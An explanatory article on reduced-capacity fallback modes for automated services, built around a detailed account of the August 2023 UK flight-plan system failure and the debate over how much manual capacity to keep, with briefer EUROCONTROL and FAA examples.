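# Fallback modes designed to run below automated capacity

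## What a reduced-capacity fallback is and how its level is set

A reduced-capacity fallback is a planned way to keep a service running at lower volume or quality after its automation fails. Usually people do by hand what a computer had been doing. Since people are slower, the operator also has to turn away or delay part of the demand. The drop in capacity can be very large. The Independent reported that when the UK's flight-planning system failed in August 2023, staff processed 60 plans an hour, compared with up to 800 by computer.

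People disagree about how low this level can sensibly be. An operator can accept a low manual minimum and limit demand to match, install a second automated system as the backup so that people never have to do the work, or keep more human capacity and depend less on automation. In each case, it needs to know how much demand the fallback can handle, how much will arrive during a failure, and how long the failure might last.

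### Redundancy, safe stops and improvisation

A reduced-capacity fallback is a kind of backup system, which is different from redundancy. Edwards and Lee reproduce a table distinguishing the two in *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, a review of air traffic research from NASA's Ames centre. Redundant parts, such as a second engine, keep the function going without interruption and at the same level of performance. A backup system replaces the failed one, possibly at a lower level of performance, as radar does for ADS-B, the satellite-based system by which aircraft report their positions. Car engineers use the similar terms "fail-operational", "fail-degraded" and "fail-safe", though Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) complain in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that people in their field mostly use the terms without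 defining them.

A safe stop is a deliberate halt to the service in a condition where nobody gets hurt. Johnson's University of Glasgow lecture slides, *Degraded Modes of Operations in Software Engineering*, describe an air traffic centre that lost its stable power supply. Within minutes three quarters of the radar displays had gone dark, and ten minutes after that the supervisor closed the airspace and told Europe's flow managers that traffic was zero. The right level for a fallback is sometimes zero. *Impact tolerances*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, makes the same allowance, since a firm that cannot vouch for its data may do more harm by carrying on than by suspending the service.

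A fallback can also be improvised. In September 2007, communications failed at the Memphis air traffic centre with about 200 aircraft in its airspace. The controllers had no local emergency procedure, so they used their own mobile phones. This worked, but nobody had determined beforehand how many aircraft they could manage that way.

The term "degraded modes" has two nearly opposite meanings. Johnson uses it for staff struggling to keep a service up with ad hoc fixes that breach safety requirements and have had no risk assessment. *Degraded Modes of Operation*, a text on the contingency guidelines of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, uses it for states short of losing the whole facility, which should not endanger anyone because the risk has been assessed in advance. Only the EUROCONTROL sense describes a reduced-capacity fallback.

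### Graceful degradation

Such a fallback is meant to degrade gracefully, which in the air traffic literature means losing function in steps while staying safe. A brittle system instead works perfectly until it fails all at once, which engineers call a cliff edge. *Graceful Degradation of Air Traffic Operations* (Gariel and Feron, 2008) traces the term "graceful degradation" to computer systems and applies it to how air traffic keeps operating safely as its equipment fails.

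Edwards and Lee use a wider definition that counts the controllers as part of the system. It requires the system to keep meeting its safety requirements "while and until demand is reduced" to what the degraded system can handle. Throughput can therefore fall as long as the system stays safe. Someone also has to manage the difficult interval after the equipment fails and before traffic thins out.

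Gariel and Feron put numbers on that interval. Draw a circle around each aircraft which no other aircraft's circle may overlap. With satellite positioning the radius can be 1.5 nautical miles, and with radar alone it has to be 2.5. If the satellite positioning fails, nobody knows the positions quite so well, and the circle has to grow at a rate of

max(V sin Δθ, ΔV)

where V is the aircraft's speed, Δθ the uncertainty in its heading and ΔV the uncertainty in its speed. At 200 knots, with a heading uncertainty of 5 degrees, the radius grows by 0.29 nautical miles a minute and reaches its full size after 3.44 minutes. That is how long the controllers have to spread the aircraft out.

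In fallback, the spacing between aircraft is 5 nautical miles instead of 3. A single line of aircraft flying at 200 knots then passes a given point at a rate of 40 an hour, down from about 67. The rate of 40 follows from the speed and the spacing; it was not chosen as a target. Most services can't calculate their fallback capacity this simply, so their operators have to determine it another way.

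### Setting the level

Designing a fallback starts with deciding which services must continue. *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, lists the factors to consider, which are how vulnerable the clients are, how many there are, how soon they need the service, and whether they could get it elsewhere. Firms can rely too heavily on the last factor. The FCA's *Operational resilience*, a set of observations issued before a compliance deadline in March 2025, notes that a few firms had left services off their lists because they expected competitors to look after the customers. Competitors may be unable to do so if they rent the same software. Australia's financial regulator, APRA, is more prescriptive. Its *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) counts payments as critical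 for a bank, claims processing for an insurer, and customer enquiries for all firms, unless the firm can justify leaving them out.

Next, the operator measures what its staff can do by hand. Suppose ten clerks each need half an hour for a case. The fallback can then handle 20 cases an hour if all ten are at their desks and have the records they need. The clerks must also be able to sustain that rate. Edwards and Lee cite research in which air traffic controllers under heavy load gave less time to each aircraft, which may have contributed to their errors. A rate measured over one good half-hour is therefore likely to be too high.

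The measurement also goes out of date. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) sorts the AI components that financial firms rely on by what would happen without them. A component is "substitutable" if another model could take its place, "degradable" if the service could revert to a manual process or a simple rules engine, and "irreducible" if there is no viable fallback. One example is an AI assistant that answers customers' first queries, backed by a staffed contact centre. The assistant is classed as degradable, but if it does well, the firm will be tempted to shrink the contact centre, and at some point the fallback will exist only in the register. Shelby doesn't count a fallback as a control if the firm has documented it but not resourced it.

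Once the fallback's capacity is set, the operator must keep demand within it. An airport spaces out arrivals or keeps departures on the ground, and a bank might accept only urgent payments. In June 2007, according to Johnson, a fault in the flight-data system at Atlanta pushed work onto the fallback site at Salt Lake City, which could not cope with the demand. It seems that nothing limited the load to what the site could handle. Controllers typed in flight data by hand and fell behind. Engineers took 12 hours to diagnose the fault, and clearing the backlog took another 6.

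Demand limits take time to work, so the service needs a buffer of stored data, stock or battery power to keep it going after the automation stops. The buffer has to last longer than it takes to notice the failure, call in staff and reduce demand. At the air traffic centre that lost its power, the battery had 13 minutes left when the technician first checked. The technician spent seven of them walking back to the power station, speaking to the technical supervisor and trying unsuccessfully to reach a head of department, then made the wrong switching decision with six minutes left. The FCA similarly describes response plans as ways to "buy time" for recovery, and found little evidence that firms had tested theirs.

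Somebody also has to decide which cases go first. If 90 arrive in an hour and the clerks can take 20, order of arrival is often a poor ranking. A bank might put wages and rent ahead of transfers between a customer's own accounts. Where cases are more alike, the order can be optimised. For example, *Toward a graceful degradation of air traffic management systems* (Gariel, 2010) models the queue of aircraft for San Francisco when the airport's landing capacity drops.

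The last step is the return to normal, which is easy to get wrong because everyone who has been waiting wants to be served at once. A careful operator releases the held cases gradually, at a rate the restored system can handle on top of the day's ordinary arrivals.

### Planned, delivered and accepted floors

"The floor" of a service can mean three different levels. The planned floor is the level promised in the contingency plan. The delivered floor is the level the fallback actually provides with the staff who turn up and the equipment that still works. The accepted floor is the lowest level that users, regulators or courts will tolerate during a failure. These levels need not be equal, and much of the argument about fallbacks comes from confusing them.

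An outage at Dublin airport in 2008 shows that the capacity a fallback delivers can be lower than the people who depend on it will accept. A faulty network card flooded the local network with spurious messages, and controllers could no longer see the identity and type of the aircraft on their radar. The air traffic authority restricted capacity for safety reasons, in the busiest period of the year. Johnson quotes Michael O'Leary, chief executive of the airline Ryanair, as saying that this was a matter of 25 arrivals and departures an hour and that controllers should be capable of handling that. O'Leary may have been wrong about what is safe without identity data, but a contingency plan that satisfies only the engineers who wrote it will meet this sort of objection the first time anyone uses it.

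### How standards state a floor

ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, includes a reduced level of service in its definition of the term. The University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary, citing the 2019 edition, defines business continuity as the capability to continue delivering products and services within acceptable timeframes "at a predefined capacity" during a disruption. This level is called the minimum business continuity objective, which is the minimum capacity or level of service acceptable to the organisation for achieving its business objectives during the disruption. The term appeared in the 2012 edition of ISO 22301, and the Oxford glossary cites it from the companion vocabulary, ISO 22300. PECB's *Key definitions used in ISO 22301 and ISO 22313* gives the example of a telephone company that aims for 50% capacity on basic voice and text messages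 during a network outage.

This is a planned minimum, set at a level "acceptable to the organisation". BCMpedia's *Minimum Business Continuity Objective (MBCO)* says that management specifies it from the top down. Customers need not have agreed to it or even know about it.

British financial regulators start from the harm instead. An impact tolerance is the greatest disruption to an important service that a firm judges tolerable. The PRA defines the limit as the point where further disruption would threaten the firm's own soundness, its insurance policyholders or the country's financial stability. The FCA's limit, which its *Operational resilience* (2026) repeats, is intolerable harm to clients or a risk to the markets. The firm assumes the failure will happen, however unlikely it is. It can then imagine longer and longer outages until the harm becomes intolerable. It also has to do this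 for peak demand, since a payment system failure does much more harm on payday than on a quiet Sunday.

Every British impact tolerance must include a length of time. A volume is optional, but the PRA gives the example that a firm might not tolerate operating below a certain percentage of normal capacity for a specified period. The FCA found that firms had mainly set durations, and a duration alone doesn't set a minimum throughput. A bank whose tolerance is "no more than 24 hours of disruption" stays within that limit whether it processes nothing for 23 hours and then recovers fully or handles 60% of payments throughout. The tolerance also doesn't specify whether a service that resumes after 23 hours at a twentieth of its usual rate counts as resumed.

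Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, requires firms to set three levels for each critical operation: a maximum period of disruption, a maximum loss of data and the minimum service levels they would maintain under alternative arrangements. APRA may set these levels itself if it sees a heightened risk or a material weakness.

Shelby points out that measuring duration or volume won't reveal when an AI model's accuracy has drifted, because the model keeps answering on time and in the right format. The service is then "continuously available and continuously wrong". Shelby recommends that firms decide in advance what level of error counts as a failure of the model. Otherwise, nobody will switch to the fallback, even if it has ample capacity.

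### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose that requests arrive at a rate D, that the automation can handle A an hour and the fallback F, and that the outage lasts T hours. While the automation is down, the queue grows by D − F every hour. Once it is back, the only capacity left over for old cases is A − D. So:

backlog = (D − F) × T

recovery time = backlog ÷ (A − D)

Suppose the automated system can handle A = 100 cases an hour, demand is D = 90 cases an hour, the fallback can handle F = 20 cases an hour, and the failure lasts T = 3 hours. The backlog is then 70 × 3 = 210 cases. The restored system has room for 10 extra cases an hour, so it needs 21 hours to clear the backlog, and the disruption lasts 24 hours in total.

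If the cases are handled in order of arrival, none waits longer than 2 hours and 20 minutes, but the waiting adds up to 2,520 case-hours, seven eighths of it after the engineers have fixed the fault. Handling urgent cases first shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for others, and a case at the bottom of the list could wait the whole 24 hours. The waiting that continues after the repair is also why the FCA distinguishes the time to restore a system from the impact tolerance, and observes that firms commonly set the restoration time well below the tolerance. With these numbers, a bank that wanted to clear every case within 24 hours would have to repair its system within three hours.

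Changing the inputs shows which of them matter most:

| Demand per hour (D) | Fallback capacity per hour (F) | Backlog after 3 hours | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 270 | 27 hours |
| 90 | 20 | 210 | 21 hours |
| 90 | 40 | 150 | 15 hours |
| 80 | 0 | 240 | 12 hours |
| 80 | 20 | 180 | 9 hours |

Doubling the number of clerks, which raises the fallback from 20 cases an hour to 40, shortens recovery by six hours. Running the automation at 80% of its capacity instead of 90% shortens it by twelve. A service at 80% with no fallback recovers sooner than one at 90% with clerks handling 40 cases an hour. But the spare capacity doesn't help anyone during the outage, so this comparison is irrelevant if those three hours are the dangerous ones. A buffer shortens T, and one hour of stored work cuts the original backlog to 140 cases and the recovery to 14 hours. As the automation grows,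 the same fallback handles a smaller share of the work, and at ten times the volume 20 cases an hour would make little difference.

The formula assumes that demand is steady, that the fallback reaches full speed in the first minute, and that nobody gives up waiting. Real demand usually dips at night, and if it fell to 50 an hour, the restored system would clear 210 cases in a little over four hours. If demand equals or exceeds A, the backlog never clears.

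If the operator instead limits demand to 20 requests an hour, no backlog forms and normal service resumes as soon as the automation does, but 210 requests are refused. Whether this is better depends on what happens to those requests. A shopper whose card payment fails may pay in cash, and that request never returns. But if all 210 requests return as soon as the system is up, the operator faces the same backlog and the same 21-hour delay. A patient whose scan the hospital postponed still needs it, and may be sicker by then.

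## The UK flight-plan failure of August 2023

The best-documented use of a reduced-capacity fallback took place on Monday 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for British aviation. At 08:32 the system that processes flight plans for UK airspace stopped, and it stayed down for almost six hours. NATS, which controls aircraft en route over the UK, investigated the failure. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, also appointed an independent panel, whose findings appear in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The two accounts agree on nearly all the facts but differ in some of their conclusions.

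### One flight plan, two shutdowns

An airline that wants to fly through controlled airspace files a flight plan giving the aircraft's type, speed and route. In Europe the plan goes first to EUROCONTROL, which checks it, adds more waypoints (named points along the route) and sends it to the countries the flight will cross. In the UK, a system called FPRSA-R then extracts the British part of the route and converts it into a format that the controllers' flight-data system can read. Controllers rely on this information to identify aircraft, and some of their tools use it to predict conflicts. FPRSA-R had handled more than 15 million plans since 2018, and its main system and backup had never both failed.

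The plan that arrived at 08:32 was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly that was already in the air. To find the British part of the route, the software looked for the points where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point, APSOV. EUROCONTROL had added the exit point, SITET, but the software needed a waypoint that was also in the airline's original plan, so it tried the next one, ETRAT, which wasn't in that plan either. The waypoint after that was Deauville in northern France, coded DVL, and the software found a DVL in the original plan. But that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, some 4,000 nautical miles away and much earlier in the flight.

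The aircraft now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software could not resolve this, so it raised a critical error, disconnected itself from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode. The backup, which ran identical software, took over, received the same plan and shut down in the same way. All this took less than 20 seconds.

Both systems shut down by design, to keep corrupt flight data away from controllers. NATS told the CAA panel that the software could not set the one bad plan aside and continue, because the error occurred before the software completed the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. NATS also said the software could not determine whether one plan was at fault or many. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, added that later messages about a flight overwrite earlier ones, so losing one message may corrupt the next. The panel still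 maintained that the design should have included some way to quarantine the plan.

Later evidence supported the panel. In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it could have handled the same plan. That version had a check that would have flagged the result as nonsensical and sent the plan to staff for manual processing, while the system kept processing the rest. The manufacturer rewrote the software in 2021 for a change in the airspace managed from Prestwick, and the new version lacked the check. NATS had not known that the check existed.

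### A fallback sized for a few corrections

The manual equipment was meant for correcting the occasional rejected plan. NATS had seven terminals for entering flight data at its Swanwick centre in Hampshire, and enough trained staff for that job. According to the CAA panel, the staff could process about 60 plans an hour. The automated system handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak.

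The manual team was constrained by how it received data as well as by the number of terminals. NATS found that all the incoming data was now reaching the team through one further terminal, which fed a single printer. The data also came in an unusual format, so staff had to translate it as they typed. The printer was wired into the system, and adding more would not have been simple. NATS's other centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, had two more entry terminals, but staff there were qualified only to make minor route amendments. NATS expected only marginal benefits from using those terminals.

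NATS did not regard any of this as a defect in the plan. According to its investigation, manual processing was "not intended to provide standby capacity", but only to maintain an acceptable level of safety. The plan therefore set no minimum for how much traffic could fly.

The service also had a buffer, because the controllers' system always held the flight data for the next four hours. This was not enough for four hours of normal service, since flight plans keep changing as aircraft leave late, take another route or fly at a different speed or height. With the automation down, staff had to type in every change, and the stored data grew steadily less accurate. They therefore concentrated on flights that were already airborne and gave less attention to new plans for aircraft still on the ground. As the failure went on, neighbouring control centres also sent more and more messages about aircraft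 for which NATS did not have the latest plan and which were due to enter UK airspace, usually within 30 to 40 minutes.

NATS told the panel that after about two hours staff can no longer keep up with changes by hand, however much data is stored. NATS's own investigation found "little-to-no benefit" in storing more than four hours' worth. This is convincing at the current rate of manual entry, but if staff could enter changes faster, the stored plans would stay usable for longer and a bigger store might be worth having.

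Some NATS staff overestimated how much time the four-hour buffer gave them and thought that traffic limits would be necessary only towards its end. The flow managers, who match traffic to capacity, used a checklist with an instruction to expect an outage of up to one hour. NATS found no plan that covered such a failure from beginning to end.

### How NATS limited the traffic

Air traffic managers mostly limit demand by keeping aircraft on the ground. NATS agrees an hourly rate with EUROCONTROL, which then allocates departure slots to match. The slots apply only to flights leaving airports in Europe and neighbouring regions, so flights from New York are exempt, as are aircraft already in the air. NATS therefore had to impose limits well before the stored data ran out at 12:32, while the aircraft were still on the ground.

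At 10:00 the supervisors met to decide what limits they would need if the engineers could not fix the fault. They chose an initial rate of 360 flights an hour, about three quarters of expected demand. NATS contacted EUROCONTROL at 10:43, which notified the airlines two minutes later.

| Time | Event | Permitted flights per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems shut down and manual entry begins | No limit |
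| 11:00 | First UK-wide limits take effect | 360 (Swanwick 300, Prestwick 60) |
| 12:30 | NATS tightens the limits, two minutes before the stored data runs out | 60 (Swanwick 40, Prestwick 20) |
| 13:00 | NATS tightens them again | 30 (Swanwick 20, Prestwick 10) |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the limits | Rising |
| 16:10 | The most restrictive UK-wide limits end | Local limits only |
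| 18:03 | The last limits end | No limit |

From 13:00, NATS permitted 30 flights an hour, although its staff could nominally enter 60 plans an hour. Staff also had to enter changes for aircraft that the limits could not hold back, using the same seven terminals. If those changes took up half of the typing, for instance, staff could enter only 30 new plans an hour. Neither investigation gives the real split or the number of plans and changes that staff entered that day, so the actual rate of manual entry is unknown.

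At 11:00, by contrast, NATS could permit six times as many flights as the manual rate because it had already stored the data for most of them.

More aircraft flew than the declared limits allowed. Flow managers kept a list of aircraft ready to leave, compared it with the controllers' workload, and let some go without a slot. NATS counted 365 such exemptions while the UK-wide limits were in force. If the rate had stayed at 30 an hour until 16:10, the limits would have admitted about 665 flights, so the exemptions added more than 50%. This discretion let NATS declare a cautious limit and then use whatever extra capacity turned out to be available, which a rigid quota would have wasted.

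### Why the repair took six hours

The faulty plan was at the front of a queue in the message switch that feeds FPRSA-R. The switch would remove the plan only after FPRSA-R confirmed processing it, which never happened. Whenever engineers restarted FPRSA-R and it reconnected, the switch sent the same plan again and the system shut down. Staff had set up a second queue to hold back new messages and believed that nothing was getting through, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for more complicated faults.

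NATS called for help one level at a time. The engineers on site tried first, and then an on-call specialist guided them remotely. At 10:12 the specialist agreed to come in and perform a full restart, which the others were not qualified to do, but heavy traffic delayed the specialist's arrival until 11:47. NATS contacted its design expert at 11:53 and the manufacturer at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer's engineers knew how the switch and FPRSA-R worked together, and had a solution within about 20 minutes. Testing took up much of the remaining time. The engineers also had trouble logging in because they had started a server that did not hold the password database.

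NATS calculates that if the specialist had not had to travel, it would have had the solution at 11:23, too late to avoid the first limits. That is probably right. But by the same calculation, automatic processing would have resumed at about 12:52, just before the tightest limit took effect, so a faster repair would have spared NATS the worst part of the day even with the same manual fallback.

### What the failure cost

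NATS examined radar data, flight data and safety reports from 08:32 to 17:00 and found no reported safety occurrence that resulted directly from the failure. The CAA panel accepted that safety under the manual arrangement had been satisfactory. This is good evidence that the limits kept traffic within what controllers could handle, though it comes from a single day.

According to EUROCONTROL's data, 5,592 flights operated in UK airspace that day, against a forecast of 7,536. The shortfall of about a quarter includes both cancelled flights and flights that went around UK airspace. It was much smaller than the drop of over 90% in processing capacity because the failure lasted for only part of the day, stored data covered the first few hours, and long-haul aircraft kept arriving. Airlines cancelled only about 4% of transatlantic flights.

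Once the automation was back, it processed the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes. In the backlog formula, A (the automation's capacity) was far larger than D (the demand), so recovery was almost immediate. Passengers formed a separate queue for seats on other aircraft. Few seats were free at the end of August, so for this queue A was barely above D, and some passengers did not complete their journeys until the following weekend.

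The airspace had spare capacity that evening. At 20:30, NATS was expecting four arrivals an hour at Gatwick, compared with the usual 20 or so. Airlines had cancelled flights in the middle of the day, when nobody could tell them how long the failure would last. At 12:45, for example, British Airways received a request from Heathrow that all airlines cancel their UK, Irish and European flights until 18:00. Automatic processing resumed less than two hours later. Almost everyone the panel asked, including people who represented passengers, thought that deciding later would have prolonged the uncertainty and probably made things worse.

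The CAA estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 were on cancelled flights, 95,000 had delays of more than three hours, and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. These figures come from airport statistics, because the airlines declined to give the panel access to their passenger lists.

The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. Airlines bore about £65 million of this, mainly for refunds, new flights, hotels and food. That estimate relies on the airlines' own declarations, which can change substantially. Ryanair first declared £15 million and later reduced it to about £4.6 million. The panel could not accurately quantify the losses of passengers, airports and tour operators. Passengers could claim reasonable expenses, but not the fixed compensation normally due for long delays, because the failure counted as an "extraordinary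 circumstance". NATS, which decides how much fallback capacity to maintain, expected to pay a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its performance targets, around 2% of the total cost of the failure.

### The recommendations on fallback capacity

The panel made 34 recommendations, two of which deal directly with the capacity of fallbacks. In the first, R1, the panel asked NATS to review its contingency arrangements so as to keep as much airspace capacity as possible available without restrictions for as long as possible, and to minimise any restrictions. The panel accepted that it would be unreasonable to expect NATS to staff a manual operation that could largely replace the automation, which NATS estimated would take about 200 more people. It wanted NATS to look for an option between that and its existing arrangements. R1 does not set a minimum number of flight plans or flights an hour.

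NATS had more specifically recommended that it review the methods and equipment for manual entry to identify changes that would speed up input. It had also recommended that it consider a cost-benefit analysis of training the Prestwick staff to enter full flight plans. The first recommendation is slightly at odds with the position that manual processing is for safety, not capacity.

R13 is that the CAA should give sufficient weight to the effect on airspace capacity when it selects air traffic systems for audit. The CAA can audit a new or modified system before approving it, but it can't audit everything (in 2023 it audited 38 of the 101 changes that NATS notified), and it chooses mainly by the risk to safety. It had not audited FPRSA-R when the system entered service in 2018 or when the manufacturer rewrote the software in 2021, largely because a failure seemed unlikely to endanger anyone.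 As expected, the 2023 failure endangered no one. But the CAA did not ordinarily consider how much capacity would be lost in fallback, provided that the fallback was safe. By that test, a fallback that handles 60 plans an hour is as good as one that handles 600, as long as somebody cuts the traffic to match.

The airlines had already objected to the safety-only standard. "Safety cannot be an excuse for inefficiency," one representative told the panel. As at Dublin in 2008, the fallback was safe but provided less capacity than the airlines would accept.

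### What changed afterwards

NATS changed FPRSA-R within about three weeks so that the same combination of waypoints could not stop it again. Progress on the fallback was slower. According to the CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025; NERL is NATS's regulated subsidiary), at the end of April 2025 NATS considered that it had met R1 by reviewing its systems and creating the new post of Traffic Volume Manager. It had submitted its evidence in March, and the CAA hoped to close the recommendation by the end of July.

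That did not happen. The CAA had reviewed the evidence and asked for more by December, when its second report under the same title (2025) came out. R1 was one of only two recommendations still open, and the CAA was confident that both would be complete within a few months.

In December 2025 the CAA classed R13 differently, as "embedded" in its regulatory oversight. This category covers actions that the CAA has planned into its processes but that have not yet produced results. It was having trouble recruiting the specialists, and expected to begin overseeing resilience in early 2026, once it had filled the vacancies. In April 2025 it had expected to finish by the end of the year.

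The December report also credits NATS's response to another incident, on 30 July 2025, with preventing a repeat of the 2023 disruption. It does not describe any manual flight-plan entry during that incident, so it is weak evidence about whether the fallback has improved.

The latest public figure for manual entry is still about 60 plans an hour. The published record does not show whether NATS has dealt with the single printer or trained the Prestwick staff to enter full plans, or how a Traffic Volume Manager would keep more aircraft flying in a similar failure.

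## The case for a low manual minimum with demand limited to match

NATS's manual fallback handles less than a tenth of normal volume, and NATS does not want to enlarge it much. NATS argues that the automation almost never fails, and that when it does, the operator's overriding duty is to keep people safe, which it can do by letting fewer aircraft take off. A workforce large enough to replace the computer would, in NATS's view, be very expensive, spend nearly all its time waiting for a failure, and make more mistakes than the computer once it had to work. NATS therefore considers a very low rate for a few hours the better option, and the CAA's panel largely accepted its argument.

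This argument applies to any service that can safely make people wait. Aircraft, for example, can wait safely on the ground before takeoff. But the argument depends on how often failures happen, what the extra staff would cost and how many mistakes they would make.

### How rare failures are

NATS's record mostly supports the claim that failures are rare. FPRSA-R, the flight-plan system that stopped in August 2023, had processed over 15 million plans before it encountered the fault responsible. The panel found that equipment failures of every kind caused just over 5% of the delay in NATS's en route airspace since 2011. Shortages of controllers and of airspace capacity caused far more. If NATS can afford more people, it could probably prevent more delay by training them as controllers than by keeping them in reserve to type in flight plans.

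The 5% figure is too low, though, because it counts minutes of delay, and a cancelled flight adds none. The statistics therefore understate how much a day of mass cancellations disrupts passengers.

There are also too few major outages to estimate their frequency reliably. The panel mentions three NATS failures in about ten years, in 2013, December 2014 and August 2023. Only the last involved FPRSA-R, which entered service in 2018.

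### What 200 more people would provide

When the panel pressed NATS on whether it could expand manual entry, NATS replied that it would need about 200 additional staff to reach 80% of FPRSA-R's processing capability by hand. They would provide round-the-clock cover for the busiest seven months of the year and cost £10.75 million annually, or about £54,000 each. If the automation failed for six hours once every nine years, NATS would staff the manual operation for about 7,700 hours for each hour it was needed.

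The estimate does not look too high. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes roughly five people, so 200 people would fill about 40 desks at any time. To reach 80% of a typical busy hour, those 40 would have to enter 500 to 580 plans an hour on top of the existing 60, or about 13 or 14 each. The seven terminals that NATS had in 2023 handled fewer than nine each. NATS would presumably need faster equipment as well as more people, so the actual cost could be higher.

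The workload also grows during a failure because airlines change more of their plans as they look for other routes and departure times. A manual team that could handle 80% of the plans on an ordinary day might therefore handle a smaller share during a failure.

NATS's other objection is that manual entry on this scale would bring a higher error rate and an unacceptable safety risk. This is plausible, because staff would be typing quickly and under pressure, at a task they almost never did for real. But the review gives no error rate. NATS could measure one fairly cheaply by having a group of staff enter a few thousand old flight plans at speed and comparing the results with the computer's.

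The panel accepted NATS's position on grounds of both safety and cost, but did not accept that it ruled out a smaller increase. A quarter of the staff might cost about £2.7 million a year and, if output rises in proportion, raise manual entry to around 190 plans an hour, three times the existing rate. The risk of errors would presumably be smaller too.

NATS also priced the alternative of keeping specialist engineers on site at both its centres at all times, instead of on call at home on weekends and public holidays. This would take 102 more staff and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. The panel doubted that year-round cover was justified, but thought there was a case for it in the summer and at other busy times. Each engineer knows roughly five systems, so they could help in many kinds of failure, whereas the typists would help only when flight-plan processing failed.

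### When the extra staff would pay for themselves

The 2023 failure cost roughly £75 million to £100 million in total. A simple break-even calculation, which is neither NATS's nor the panel's, divides that cost by the annual cost of the standby staff:

£75 million ÷ £10.75 million a year = 7.0 years

£100 million ÷ £10.75 million a year = 9.3 years

On cost alone, the staff would be worth having only if they averted a loss of this size about once every seven to nine years. NATS's previous major outage was on 12 December 2014, more than eight and a half years before the 2023 failure, so at first sight the scheme would roughly break even.

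But this calculation favours the scheme. It assumes that the staff would avert the whole loss, although they could at best reach 80% of normal processing. If they averted 80% of the loss, they would have to do so once every five and a half to seven and a half years. It also assumes that they would be on duty when the failure happened. NATS's summer season runs from April to October, so a seven-month roster would have left nobody at the extra terminals in December 2014. And it assumes that typing could fix every failure, when many would involve radar, radio or the controllers' own workstations. It includes no money for equipment beyond NATS's estimate, and none for the cost of mistakes.

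Other omissions favour the scheme. Some of the passengers' losses, such as missing a wedding, have no obvious price. A longer failure could also cost much more than the one in 2023, which NATS fixed within six hours.

The standby staff would cost just under £7 a flight. EUROCONTROL forecast 7,536 flights in UK airspace for 28 August 2023, and seven months at that rate comes to about 1.6 million flights. An airline might reasonably pay this to avoid a rare and very bad day, just as people buy insurance that loses them money on average.

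All this makes the 200-person scheme a poor investment, though not an absurd one. The calculation doesn't rule out a smaller scheme, because the first few extra typists may be worth more than the last few. The first few would update the plans of aircraft already in the air, and that work limits how many others can take off.

### Two minimums designed in advance

A planned minimum can be higher than NATS's, even without a large standby workforce. EUROCONTROL normally uses a computer to allocate departure slots across Europe. The computer compares airlines' planned flights with the capacity of each block of airspace, and delays departures that would overload a block. If the computer fails, EUROCONTROL replaces the calculated slots with fixed intervals between departures from each airport.

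Planners calculate the intervals in advance so that staff can look them up during a failure, when calculating them by hand would take far too long. EUROCONTROL's *ATFCM Procedural Contingency Plan* (summer 2018 edition) bases the intervals on simulated traffic. It has separate schedules for weekdays, Saturdays and Sundays, and covers 58 local flow-management positions from Algeria to Ukraine.

The plan came into force on 25 March 2018. Nine days later, on 3 April, the slot computer failed. EUROCONTROL said the contingency plan reduced the European network's capacity by about 10%, and warned that about half of the 29,500 flights expected that day could face delays.

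A 10% cut in capacity can delay half the flights when a network has little slack. Suppose a block of airspace can handle 100 flights an hour and 95 arrive, so none has to wait. If capacity falls to 90, the queue grows by five flights an hour, and every flight that joins it is late. After eight hours, however, a new arrival still waits only about 27 minutes. The proportion of flights delayed is therefore a poor measure of the harm a fallback does.

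NATS could not have copied this solution in August 2023 because it had lost its supply of new flight data. Nobody can prepare that data months ahead, since an aircraft's exact route varies from day to day. When EUROCONTROL's slot computer fails, controllers still have their radar and flight data, and only the spacing of departures becomes cruder. But the EUROCONTROL plan shows that, with preparation, a fallback can sometimes preserve most of a service's capacity with hardly any extra staff.

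The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has designed a minimum for another kind of failure, the loss of satellite navigation. Before satellites, pilots navigated between ground radio beacons called VORs. The FAA is closing many of these beacons but keeping what it calls a minimum operational network. According to its handbook for pilots, the *Aeronautical Information Manual*, an aircraft anywhere in the contiguous United States must be within 100 nautical miles of an airport where it can make an instrument landing without satellite navigation. Pilots should also receive a beacon almost continuously at 5,000 feet above the ground, except in the western mountains, where the FAA is keeping nearly all the existing beacons. The FAA's 2016 plan would cut the number of VORs in the contiguous United States from 896 to about 590.

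Under this rule, a light aircraft travelling at 120 knots could reach one of the designated airports within 50 minutes, but the rule doesn't determine how many aircraft can fly. If satellite navigation failed over a busy region, the pilots of hundreds of aircraft might want to land at the same few airports, and controllers would still have to keep other aircraft on the ground. Navigating with the minimum network is also less efficient, according to the handbook. Many airliners can instead find their position from a separate set of distance-measuring beacons, so the minimum network is mainly for aircraft that can't.

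The FAA can leave a traffic volume out of its minimum because a ground stop, its strongest limit on demand, needs little preparation. The beacons let aircraft already in the air land safely, and the ground stop keeps others from joining them.

### A minimum of zero

On Friday 13 November 2026, the FAA halted nearly all departures in the United States for about five hours. This is the extreme case of a low minimum, in which the operator accepts no new demand.

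According to the FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)*, a ground stop is one of the most restrictive ways to manage air traffic, and staff must evaluate milder methods before imposing one nationally. Its uses include situations where a facility can provide only part of its air traffic control, or none. Even then, some service continues, because controllers still have to guide the aircraft already flying.

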